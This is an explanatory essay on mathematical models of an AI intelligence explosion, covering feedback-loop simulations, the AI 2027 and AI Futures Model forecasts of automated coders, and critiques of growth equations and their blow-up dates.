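The initial speed-up in research depends on the definition of automation. Davidson and Houlden assumed that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times the labour. In their equation, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the speed of research by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they duplicate each other's work and need computing for experiments. Thinking 30 times as fast avoids the duplication, so it multiplies the speed by 30^0.5, or 5.5,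 for a combined speed-up of 15 times. In a survey, five AI researchers gave estimates equivalent to about 10 times on average when asked directly, and 28 times when asked about each source of speed-up separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median estimate of 8 times, partly because weaker AI systems may already have made the easy improvements.

For r, they started from a measured value of 1.4 in image recognition and made five adjustments, some up and some down, to reach 1.2. The distance to the ceiling is even less certain. They guessed that training the first fully automated researcher would take 10^28 calculations, compared with an estimated 10^24 for a human brain's lifetime of learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a ten-thousandfold improvement, with a range from a hundredfold to a millionfold. They estimated that better data and learning algorithms could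 go beyond the brain by another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.

The results give the chance that several years of AI progress, measured at the recent pace, happen within a short period. Half of that pace came from software and half from more computing, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. For comparison, the last column below gives the chance if software progress stayed at its initial speed, with no feedback and no ceiling.

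| Progress | Within | Simulation | Constant initial speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years or more | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years or more | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years or more | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the two columns are almost the same because some runs accelerate, others slow down, and the effects on these two probabilities roughly balance. The chance of three years of progress in one year therefore depends mostly on the assumed initial speed-up, not on the feedback that defines an intelligence explosion. Feedback matters more over shorter periods. Over four months, it doubles the chance of three years of progress and accounts for the entire chance of ten years.

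Davidson and Houlden compared three years of progress to the step from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, or from ChatGPT to OpenAI's o3. Three years of progress is a thousandfold increase in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the software.

They also tried including the time needed to train each new system, which hardly changed the results. When they let AI's contribution build up gradually over five years, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32 percent, presumably because this version started with higher returns and a more distant ceiling.

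All these figures assume that AI has automated the research, that the supply of computing then stays constant, that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe, and that extra effective compute keeps improving capabilities as much as it has in recent years.

### Feedback through chips and the economy

Holding computing constant simplifies the model, but AI could also do research on chips and help to manufacture them. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the research organisation Forethought estimated the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress on its own: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. It thought acceleration was even more likely with all three working together.

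Two feedback loops can make progress accelerate together even if progress would slow with either one alone. Suppose AI labour is proportional to software efficiency times the computing power that a dollar buys, and AI does the research on both. If each doubling of cumulative research effort produces 0.6 doublings of software efficiency and 0.6 doublings of computing power per dollar, it produces 1.2 doublings of AI labour. Progress accelerates because the two loops' r values, each below 1, add up to more than 1.

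Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derived a general condition of this kind for an economy with many research sectors, where advances in one make research in others more productive. Their model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes super-exponential if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas.

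A simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, with software research fully automated and 5 percent of tasks in other sectors automated, reached a finite-time singularity within six years. In the model, bottlenecks don't overturn this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The six-year figure is not comparable with Davidson and Houlden's one-year periods, because it measures the time until the equation's solution becomes infinite, not until progress is several times as fast.

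Their paper is important mainly because it shows the range of cases in which an explosion is possible. A low r for software alone would be strong evidence against an explosion with fixed hardware, but much weaker evidence against one in which chips and investment also respond.

### Putting a date on the start

None of these models predicts the year when AI takes over AI research. The best-known attempts come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario with a two-part quantitative forecast.

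The timelines part estimates when AI will become a superhuman coder, which matches the best human programmers but is weaker at choosing which research to do. The takeoff part covers the progress from there to a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researchers at everything, and then towards superintelligence.

The takeoff part relies less on r than Eth and Davidson's analysis does. Davidson and Houlden say the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would take to reach superhuman AI without AI help, then allowed for how much AI speeds up the work. Suppose people would need ten years to get from one milestone to the next without AI, and that AI multiplies research speed by 5 at the start and by 50 at the end. If the multiplier rises exponentially with progress, the ten years shrink to about nine and a half months. The equation in this example is Moravec's dW/dt =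 exp(W), with knowledge, W, measured in years of unaided human progress. A forecast that ends at a final milestone doesn't need to follow the equation's solution to infinity.

The results depend heavily on how much AI is assumed to speed up software progress. *AI 2027* estimated that a superhuman coder would speed it up fivefold and a superhuman researcher 417-fold. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of an explosion faster than *AI 2027*'s median scenario at about 20 percent. The forecasters also disagreed about when superhuman coders would arrive. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines part of *AI 2027*, expected them to take about three times as long as the others did.

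The group replaced these calculations at the end of 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which simulates the whole process. In its first stage AI automates coding, in its second it automates research taste (the judgement of which experiments are worth running), and in its third the feedback may become an intelligence explosion. The main milestones are:

- Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
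- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Artificial superintelligence.

AI's contribution is continuous in the model, which combines human programmers and AI systems into a total supply of coding labour. More coding labour and better research taste speed up software progress. This raises effective compute, which lets AI automate more of the work. Progress therefore begins to speed up before the first milestone.

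The model originally used time horizons, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR, to set the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether the trend will stay exponential. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objected that changing one of the model's 33 parameters, which governs how quickly the time horizon's growth speeds up, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and predicts 99% automation of AI R&D in about 2032.

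In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has so far risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance. The group prefers the other, which uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

A simplified version of the uplift method uses three numbers. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the method extrapolates the excess over 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2 today, that the excess doubles every five months, and that the uplift for an Automated Coder is 20. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

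| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Time from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The present uplift matters more than the final one, but the evidence about it is poor. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated an uplift of 4 on average, which Kokotajlo suspects is too high. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought these figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound.

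The group's published medians have moved both ways since *AI 2027*. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), released in April, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The August update shortened the group's timelines slightly again. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, gave a 60 percent chance there of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. The group now makes all its forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, so they do not account for government action to slow it.

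### The case for sampling uncertain inputs

All these forecasters admit that they don't know their inputs. They argue that a model can still produce useful probabilities if they run it many times, each time with values drawn from the plausible ranges. They treat the share of runs that reach a result as that result's probability.

Unlike choosing one best guess for each input, this accounts for how likely different values are to occur together. Someone may think that a very high r and a very large initial speed-up are both possible without knowing how likely the combination is. If each has a one-in-four chance and they are independent, both occur in about one run in 16. People are bad at combining several such judgements in their heads, especially when the inputs affect each other's consequences, but a simulation does it consistently. A reader who rejects the results can also enter different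 ranges in Davidson and Houlden's online tool and see which of them changes the answer.

The resulting probabilities still depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60 percent chance that progress will accelerate, which follows almost directly from their range for r, since 58 percent of the values they draw are above 1. The estimate is therefore a result of their judgement about r, not evidence for it.

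Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say its exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". Their broader conclusion is that AI progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as recently, and might be more than 10 times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works. The lower figures held up in both variations of the model. The 30-times limit is less secure because it depends on the ceiling. The model puts the ceiling at most 16 years of progress away, so no run can contain 30 years of progress, but they describe the distance to the ceiling as a massive uncertainty.

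The AI Futures Project defends its results differently, by noting that estimates based on time horizons, revenue and coding uplift gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo says he guessed the parameters without working out in advance what they would imply, and he takes the agreement as some reason for more confidence.

Using three methods gives some reason to trust the forecast, though a limited one. All three estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs, and the same model then estimates when that level will be reached. If effective compute grows more slowly than the model assumes, all three dates are too early. The same forecasters chose the parameters for every method. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland looked at the results of the simplified uplift model before he set his own uplift estimates.

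The published forecasts combine the model's output with the forecasters' own judgment. Halstead thought the model was too confident when it gave 70 percent by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035, so he lowered both figures by about ten points. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for data shortages and undiscovered mistakes in the model. He similarly chose 2030 over the *AI 2027* model's median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, and he now thinks the later date looks more accurate. These corrections are sensible, since sampling the inputs covers uncertainty about their values but not the possibility that the equations are wrong.

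Another year of evidence should narrow the forecast's range on average, though not in every case, according to a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog. If progress matches or exceeds the forecast, confidence will probably rise a little. If progress is slower, the range may widen, because computing and the research workforce are expected to grow more slowly in later years, and the remaining probability would then be spread over more of those years.

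## The objection that the models are ridiculous

Some critics reject the growth equations whatever numbers go into them. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) attributed belief in a singularity to "sloppy reasoning", wishful thinking and the seductive power of extrapolation. Such scorn combines several complaints that need different answers: that a prediction of infinity discredits the equation behind it, that nobody can predict minds superior to their own, that intelligence has no units, and that modellers choose whichever curve gives the result they want.

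### Infinity as a refutation

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, wrote in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the first of four blog posts the center published in January 2018, that he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting machine intelligence to improve infinitely fast. The doubling time would have to keep shrinking until it reached zero. He added that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially, and that even faster-than-exponential growth need not become infinite.

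Some economists make it a rule that knowledge cannot become infinite in finite time. Hakenes and Irmen, who allowed only an exponent of exactly 1, took this rule from the growth theorist Robert Solow, according to Sandberg. The rule excludes any exponent above 1 before anyone compares it with data.

Another version of the complaint is that the infinity is too easily removed to matter. In a comment for Hanson's 1998 *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote that a "simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and that such terms always exist. He had in mind glitches, power failures and hostility from the rest of humanity.

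It is easy to try this out on the earlier example with p = 2, which starts at 1 and becomes infinite after 2.9 years. The simplest resistance is a drag proportional to A:

dA/dt = kA² − cA

If c is half of k, the drag cancels half of the initial growth. But the squared term soon outgrows it, and A still becomes infinite, after 4 years. A drag that grows faster than A² does remove the infinity. For example,

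dA/dt = kA² − (k/M)A³

makes A level off at M. The table compares these cases.

| Resistance | A reaches 5 | A reaches 500 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.31 years | 2.88 years | Infinite at 2.89 years |
| Drag proportional to A | 3.39 years | 3.99 years | Infinite at 4 years |
| Cubic term, M = 1,000 | 2.31 years | 2.90 years | Levels off at 1,000 |
| Cubic term, M = 10 | 2.94 years | Never | Levels off at 10 |

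Benford was right that some resistive term will always remove the infinity, and real systems surely contain one. But a term that stops growth at a thousand times the starting level delays the rise to 500 by only about a week. The length of the delay depends on how early the resistance becomes strong, which we can't infer from its existence alone.

The example supports Sandberg's reply to Hakenes and Irmen that a model need not hold for all time. He also argues that a growth model's plausibility depends more on how well it fits past and present growth than on how it might break down in the future. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that near a blow-up, a curve may fit for only a short time but cover many orders of magnitude of capability. By that paper's standard, the model succeeds if it predicts this stretch better than equally simple alternatives, such as an exponential, and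 explains why growth is speeding up.

The standard is fair, but it also requires modellers to say roughly where their equations will fail. Almost any outcome would satisfy the claim that an equation will fail "before infinity". Solomonoff met this requirement when he claimed only a factor of 100.

Felten's empirical premise is also open to question. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied under the post that, over the long run, almost every measure of human output has grown super-exponentially. Population once grew by 0.001 percent a year, then by 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent. He agreed that growth rates can't rise forever, but thought the question was whether technology leaves room for growth of 10 or 100 percent a year, which most people would call a singularity even though nothing became infinite.

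Felten began his second post by saying that he had ruled out faster-than-exponential growth. His first post did so only if readers accept the premise that Christiano disputed. Double exponential growth, for instance, is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time, so an objection to infinities does not rule it out.

### Minds that nobody can predict

Vinge's argument would make any model of a singularity pointless, even one with no infinity in it. In *Omni* in 1983, he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, the world will "pass far beyond our understanding". He reached this view as a novelist, and complained that it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. He said an author setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. He later compared people trying to understand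 their superhuman successors to goldfish trying to understand people.

After the written comments, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the idea for two weeks on the Extropians mailing list. Vinge joined in and reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances.

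The argument is a serious objection to growth equations. Once machines do the research, every term in the equation describes the work of minds nobody has observed, yet the exponent comes from records of human researchers. A superhuman researcher might find methods that change the exponent, or might lose interest in building successors.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied to Vinge in Hanson's collection by separating three claims: that progress will become extremely fast, that superintelligence will appear, and that what follows is unpredictable. He argued that the first two could be true and the third false. Unpredictability is a very strong claim, because it means that people cannot know about the later world, not merely that they don't yet. If it were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make the transition go well, since nobody could foresee the effects of present actions.

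Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, economic reasoning would predict part of their behaviour. If they had the values their makers intended, those values would indicate what they would build. He accepted that their makers could mistakenly give them values nobody wanted.

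In the collection, the physicist Michael Nielsen applied the word "ridiculous" to Vinge's side of this question, the claim that people can't make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. He argued that an uncertain prediction is still useful if it gives some futures a higher probability than others, as the polls did before the 1996 American presidential election. Physics already rules some futures out. In 1982, for example, researchers used only facts known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. If the proof is right, a superintelligence can't copy one either.

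Others attacked the comparison with animals. On the mailing list, Hal Finney pointed out that insects predict people quite well in the ways that matter to insects. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, often rightly. People might likewise predict some simple things about their successors, even if they couldn't understand those successors' thoughts. Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand people because goldfish can't form abstract ideas at all, whereas people can and already have sciences of mind that cover many kinds of mind besides their own.

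Damien Sullivan, another participant, thought that a sort of superhuman intelligence was already familiar. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet companies design and build them. Economists forecast the output of such companies every year without understanding the products.

A growth equation predicts only the rate of progress, not its content. In chess, a player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should take 64 percent of the points, and a spectator who knows the ratings can predict the score without foreseeing any of the stronger player's moves.

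However, the spectator relies on ratings from past games, and superhuman researchers have no such record. Vinge's argument doesn't show that their speed is unknowable in principle, but it does show that we have less of the usual evidence the further the machines move from human ability. The problem is smallest for forecasts of the first months after automation, when the machines resemble a large number of fast human experts, and largest for forecasts of the final approach to a blow-up date.

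Vinge did not treat the limit as absolute either. He told the list that he liked to speculate about the later world, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. He thought a very sudden takeoff was the most likely outcome. The second most likely, in his view, was no singularity at all, because people would fail to manage the complexity of software. Hanson took this as a retreat. He concluded that Vinge meant little more by "singularity" than that big changes would follow superhuman intelligence, and that Vinge's opinions about speed were separate from the concept and had no worked-out defence.

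### Intelligence without units

An equation for intelligence needs numerical values for it, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes two obstacles to finding them. First, people disagree about what intelligence is. Some identify it with a wide range of capabilities, while the AI researcher François Chollet identifies it with the efficiency of learning new ones. Second, even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems from least to most intelligent, the ranking would not show how far apart they are.

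Felten's posts show how much can depend on this. In his second post for Princeton CITP, he used chess to argue that self-improvement might bring sharply diminishing returns. Over more than thirty years, the computing power and the algorithms behind chess programs improved exponentially, but the programs' Elo ratings rose in almost a straight line. Designing machines might be similar, so that a machine's skill as a designer rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, I. Felten let this skill set the speed of progress:

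dI/dt = log I

Intelligence at time t then grows roughly as t log t, which is only slightly faster than linear growth, so there is no explosion. Felten found it very plausible from his study of computational complexity that machine design works this way, though he didn't claim to know that it does. He thought that people who expect an explosion have the burden of showing otherwise.

The result depends on an assumption about units. In Felten's equation, a designer of a given skill adds a fixed *amount* of intelligence each year. In the hardware models, a steady research effort improves computers by a fixed *percentage*. If skill sets the percentage instead, the equation becomes

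dI/dt = I log I

and growth is double exponential. Suppose both equations start where log I is 1, and at the same speed. By the time intelligence has grown about tenfold under Felten's equation, it has grown by a factor of more than 10¹⁶ under the other one. Both equations are consistent with the evidence from chess.

Some readers told Felten that a steady gain in Elo points is really an exponential gain in quality. The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two ratings. In his reply, Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten exponentiated each rating to define "ExpElo", which makes identical predictions from the ratio between two ratings. Any improving quantity can be exponentiated in the same way.

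Felten preferred Elo as the more natural measure. Chess officials had adopted it long before anyone argued about AI, and the United States Chess Federation uses it to divide players into classes 200 points wide. A reader, Sami Liedes, objected that games only show which player is better, so any numerical ratings are arbitrary and their growth isn't evidence of anything. Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess.

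If Liedes is right, a claim that intelligence is growing exponentially has no definite meaning. A claim that it is heading for a blow-up holds up better, because taking logarithms does not move a blow-up date. Let B be the logarithm of A. Then B rises at a speed of (dA/dt)/A, which is the percentage growth rate of A. If A grows exponentially, that rate is constant and B rises in a straight line, as in Felten's example. If instead dA/dt = kA², then

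dB/dt = kA = k exp(B)

This is the form of Moravec's equation for knowledge. A and B follow different equations but become infinite at the same time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. Similar measures always blow up at the same time or not at all.

A quantity with an upper limit also has one after taking its logarithm. Felten cited research by Ken Regan that put the rating of a perfect chess player at about 3600, when the best programs were rated about 3400 to 3500. Since nobody can exceed perfect play, Felten expected progress to flatten within a few years on either scale, logarithmic or not.

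The measures no longer agree when one can become infinite while another reaches a finite value. Suppose a system fails at half its tasks, and its failure rate then falls by five percentage points a year.

| Year | Failure rate | Tasks per failure | Doublings of tasks per failure, counted from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 25% | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 10% | 10 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 5% | 20 | 4.3 |
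| 9.9 | 0.5% | 200 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0% | infinite | infinite |

The number of tasks per failure follows the growth equation with p = 2 exactly. Its blow-up date is year 10, when its logarithm, in the last column, also becomes infinite. Both become infinite only because the steadily falling failure rate reaches zero that year. Physicists call this kind of infinity a coordinate singularity. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations for a black hole became infinite at its edge, and physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates.

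METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the number of tasks per failure. An infinite time horizon would mean that a system does the kinds of task in the benchmark perfectly, however long they are. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. So infinity on a popular scale could be possible and harmless, and predicting it doesn't by itself refute a model or show that a singularity is coming.

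The recent software models avoid the problem by counting the human researchers that a stock of AI systems could replace, rather than measuring intelligence, which lacks the natural unit that researchers have. This is a good answer, but it narrows the conclusion. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check, so even an unlimited supply of artificial researchers using present methods might do poorly where nobody has a clear way to score the output.

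Error rates also have a natural unit, and Felten used them in his fourth post, in Freedom to Tinker's *Archives for January 2018* (2018), to ask what improvement is worth. If an AI system's error rate at some task halves at regular intervals, the system adds nothing while people are better at the task. Once it overtakes them, its value rises quickly and then flattens out. After three more halvings, it has delivered seven eighths of the gain that perfection would bring. Over a long period, this growth in value looks like a single step up rather than an explosion.

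Felten admitted that the model may be too pessimistic, because doing one task better can help with others. That omission is decisive for the question of an intelligence explosion, because the task that matters there is AI research, which is valuable because it makes other systems better.

### Curves that modellers choose

Nordmann's complaint was about method, and one of his examples was a forecast that brain-computer links would be as fast as speech by 2020. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute through such a link, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. The forecast assumed that progress would continue at that rate. Nordmann objected that sending the bits takes great concentration, and that making it easy would require far more knowledge of how thoughts correspond to brain activity.

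The arithmetic is also shaky because two measurements aren't enough to determine which curve to fit, so the forecaster has to choose one. Speech at 150 words a minute is about 6,000 bits a minute by the same calculation. An exponential through the two measurements reaches that rate around 2013, while a straight line reaches it in the 2630s.

More data don't always help. The physicist Theodore Modis collected turning points in evolution and history and found that an S-shaped curve fitted them best, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of fundamental change doubles every decade, as Sandberg recounts. Sandberg warns that people who believe in a certain type of singularity are more likely to try fitting models that have one.

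Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to Hanson's collection, also suspected bias in which quantities people choose to extrapolate. Futurists first extrapolated population and then energy use, and growth in both slowed. They then turned to expansion into space and, before that had time to slow, to computer memory and speed. Chislenko thought that people naturally pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, and that all earlier history then looks like preparation for it. He recalled calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

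Bias can also work against models of explosive growth. Sandberg noticed that economists usually seem to choose equations that make such growth impossible, and Hakenes and Irmen had amended an earlier model of their own to rule it out. The scarcity of explosions in published growth theory is therefore weak evidence against them. Still, those who predict an explosion have to justify their curve. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the hypothesis rests on "undersupported growth assumptions" and that its leading philosophical defences fail to overcome the case for scepticism.

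The most detailed attack of this kind was on *AI 2027*. In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* after examining the written forecast and its code. One of the forecast's methods extrapolated METR's time horizon, using an exponential in some runs of the simulation and, in others, a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The second curve is close to the growth equation with an exponent of 1.15, so it has a blow-up date.

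titotal's main finding was that, on this curve, the forecast hardly depends on how capable AI is today. Suppose that the first doubling takes five months. All the later doublings put together, however many there are, take only another 45. The table shows how long the time horizon needs to reach 2,000 hours, about a working year.

| Time horizon today | Each doubling 10 percent shorter | Exponential |
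|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 34 months | 55 months |
| 1 second | 45 months | 114 months |

Starting 3,600 times lower on the accelerating curve delays the forecast date by less than a year, so the date depends mostly on the assumed acceleration and very little on the present state of the technology. titotal also found that this curve matched METR's past measurements badly. For the forecast's other method, the forecasters described fitting a curve to scores on a set of AI research tasks, but the simulation instead used their own estimates of when AI would master those tasks.

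Lifland replied for the authors. He accepted several of the corrections and revised the model, but he defended the accelerating curve. He argued that an AI system that can do everything people can do should be able to handle tasks of any length, so its time horizon must eventually become infinite, which an exponential never does. Going from one-month to two-month tasks may also require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Lifland also defended the rough modelling, arguing that people have to make plans about AI anyway and will otherwise rely on guesses that nobody can inspect.

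The defence answers part of the critique. It gives a reason for using a curve with a blow-up date, and an infinite time horizon is the harmless kind of infinity, so the infinity alone does not count against the model. But the defence does not justify the 10 percent figure. If each doubling were 5 percent shorter than the last, the whole series would take 100 months instead of 50, and the same reasoning would support that figure equally well. The group's later model kept much of this weakness, since METR could move the model's date by two decades by changing the acceleration parameter.

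Some growth models are more open to the objection than others. Solomonoff and Moravec derived the shape of their curves from a claim about what researchers do, which a critic can dispute. In the time-horizon method, by contrast, the acceleration was an input.

### Models as a way to expose assumptions

Sandberg, following the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, warns against taking these models too literally. On this view, a model is useful because its maker has to state assumptions openly, so other people can challenge them.

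The dispute over *AI 2027* supports this view. Because *AI 2027* had published its equation and code, titotal could discover that the starting point hardly mattered. If it had said only that AI was improving fast and would probably automate programming within a few years, nobody could have found the flaw. Likewise, Felten's verbal claim that machine design may be like chess sounds like one hypothesis, and it takes the equation to show that it is at least two, with opposite consequences.

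Mitchell Porter, a contributor to Hanson's collection, suggested doing this systematically by gathering all the scenarios, including those without a singularity, and listing the questions on which they differ. Each question would become an axis of a large table, and each scenario would fill the cell that matches its answers. The empty cells would show combinations that nobody has thought through. Porter also wanted working models of how hard it is to increase intelligence with given resources, though he warned that a model is only as good as its inputs.

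Heylighen's view is a defense against ridicule only if people use the model as he describes. Moravec did when he tried different relations to see which led to infinity. A forecaster who gives a year for superhuman coders is using the model to predict, and has to defend the numbers as well as the equation.

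## The view that the results are lower bounds

Forecasters can also answer critics by arguing that their numbers underestimate progress. The usual growth models let only one thing improve, either the speed of the researchers or the efficiency of their software. Real developers could improve several things at once, including how intelligent the systems are. A model that omits the most powerful source of progress would then give a lower bound on what to expect. On this argument, the crudeness that critics object to is a reason to take the models seriously. But the argument works only if the omitted factors would, on balance, speed up progress.

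### From "pessimistic" to "lower bound"

The idea goes back to the mailing list where Yudkowsky presented his doublings in 1996. He had first argued that a smarter being is better at inventing still smarter beings, and that this is "why everything goes to infinity". With the doublings, he reached the same conclusion without assuming any gain in intelligence, so he later called their four-year figure pessimistic.

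Calling a figure pessimistic is a weaker claim than calling it a minimum, and the essay that gave the figure was not mainly meant as a forecast. Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay in a message, *Sites*, that described it as an attempt to "drive home the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". The essay also urged readers to reach the singularity as fast as possible. In the passage that Papworth quotes, Yudkowsky gives the date as 2021 and adds that he would like to do it sooner. If the date depends on effort, it could also slip past 2021 for lack of effort.

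Yudkowsky returned to the model in 2008, during a long written debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI might take off. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, imagined that everyone in the economy was an upload, a human mind running as software, and that the uploads ran on the chips they made. Let y be the time that the uploads have experienced, and let R(y) be the speed of the chips they can build after that much research. Then

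dy/dt = R(y)

If R is exponential, this is Moravec's equation for knowledge, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Yudkowsky said that the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic" and named three things it left out, all of which would speed up progress. Cheaper chips would let the economy run more researchers, and a company might be able to pay for faster ones. Above all, someone would try to make the uploads more intelligent, and they would then improve themselves further.

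But the scenario also assumes that several obstacles are absent. Robots and sensors speed up with the minds, so experiments and factories never hold the researchers back. Chips in the scenario have not yet reached physical limits. The customers and investors are uploads too, so demand and money keep pace. Hanson replied that the model was "extremely stark" and left out what even the simplest growth models usually include. Those models include capital and labour, and a shortage of either can slow growth.

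*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the software-efficiency model "something of a lower bound" because AI systems that do research can always work on their intelligence instead of their efficiency, and the best path presumably includes some of both.

### How large the omitted gains could be

The view is most persuasive if better minds matter far more than faster ones. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky noted that a chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's cranial capacity but cannot do in four years what a person does in one. He put the genetic overlap between the two species at 95 percent, yet a chimpanzee cannot do in 100 years what a person does in 95. If AI systems can surpass people by a comparable margin, a model in which they only think faster misses most of the effect.

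A machine with all human abilities might also exceed people from the start. In *Singularity Analysis*, a page of what he called educated guesses, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that such a machine would combine human thought with the speed of ordinary software. In his example, a combination of the chess champion Garry Kasparov and the chess computer Deep Blue could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and check a million moves in a fraction of a second. Similarly, a programmer with a built-in sense for code, comparable to human vision, would write and debug programs much faster than people.

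He also described a gain from removing waste. The first machine to match people might need a hundred times the computing power of a brain because of its crude design. If it then became as efficient as a brain, it would need only one percent of its hardware to match people and could use the rest to improve further. Getting the same gain from hardware alone would take six or seven doublings of computing power. The speed model omits this gain, but the recent models of software efficiency include it.

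Nobody has a good estimate of what greater intelligence would add. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, noted that nobody had formally modelled smarter systems that produce even smarter ones. It quoted Sandberg's view that such a model would require an understanding of superhuman minds, or at least "a way to bound their capacities and growth rates". In *New report*, his announcement of the paper, Yudkowsky called the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a system improves when it invests things like faster computers in its own development.

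The announcement gave the growth of human ancestors' brains over evolutionary time as one example of relevant evidence. Yudkowsky took this growth as a sign that extra brain had become more useful for survival, presumably because its wiring had improved, rather than as data on how intelligence scales with brain size. If so, better design raised the returns on size, and a model that considered only size would miss that gain. The example is better evidence that the gain exists than of how large it is, since evolutionary fitness is not research output. In 2026 *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* still described the modelling of an actual intelligence explosion as an important gap.

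### The comparison argument

The comparison principle described earlier follows from the time that each small gain takes. Let f(A) be the speed of growth at level A in a model, and F(A) the real speed at that level. If F(A) is at least as large as f(A) at every level, no gain takes longer in reality than in the model. Adding up the gains from the starting level to any higher level gives

∫ dA/F(A) ≤ ∫ dA/f(A)

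The real quantity therefore reaches every level no later than the model does. If it starts higher, it has even less far to climb.

The argument depends on comparing how fast the quantity and the model grow at the same level, not on the same date. A quantity that started ahead of the model may grow faster this year than the model predicted, even if it grows more slowly than the model at every level. Fast recent progress therefore does not by itself show that a model is a lower bound.

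The starting level can matter as much as the speed. In the earlier example with p = 2, the quantity starts at 1 and becomes infinite after 2.9 years. If the equation is correct but the first systems have half the assumed capacity, it takes 5.8 years.

The speed condition is sufficient for a bound but stricter than necessary. A quantity that grows faster than the model at first can grow more slowly later, as long as it reaches each level no later than the model does. Suppose a model doubles every two years, while the real quantity takes one year for its first doubling and three for its second. Both reach four times the starting level after four years, so the bound still holds. If the next doubling also takes three years, the real quantity reaches eight times the starting level after seven years instead of six, and the bound fails.

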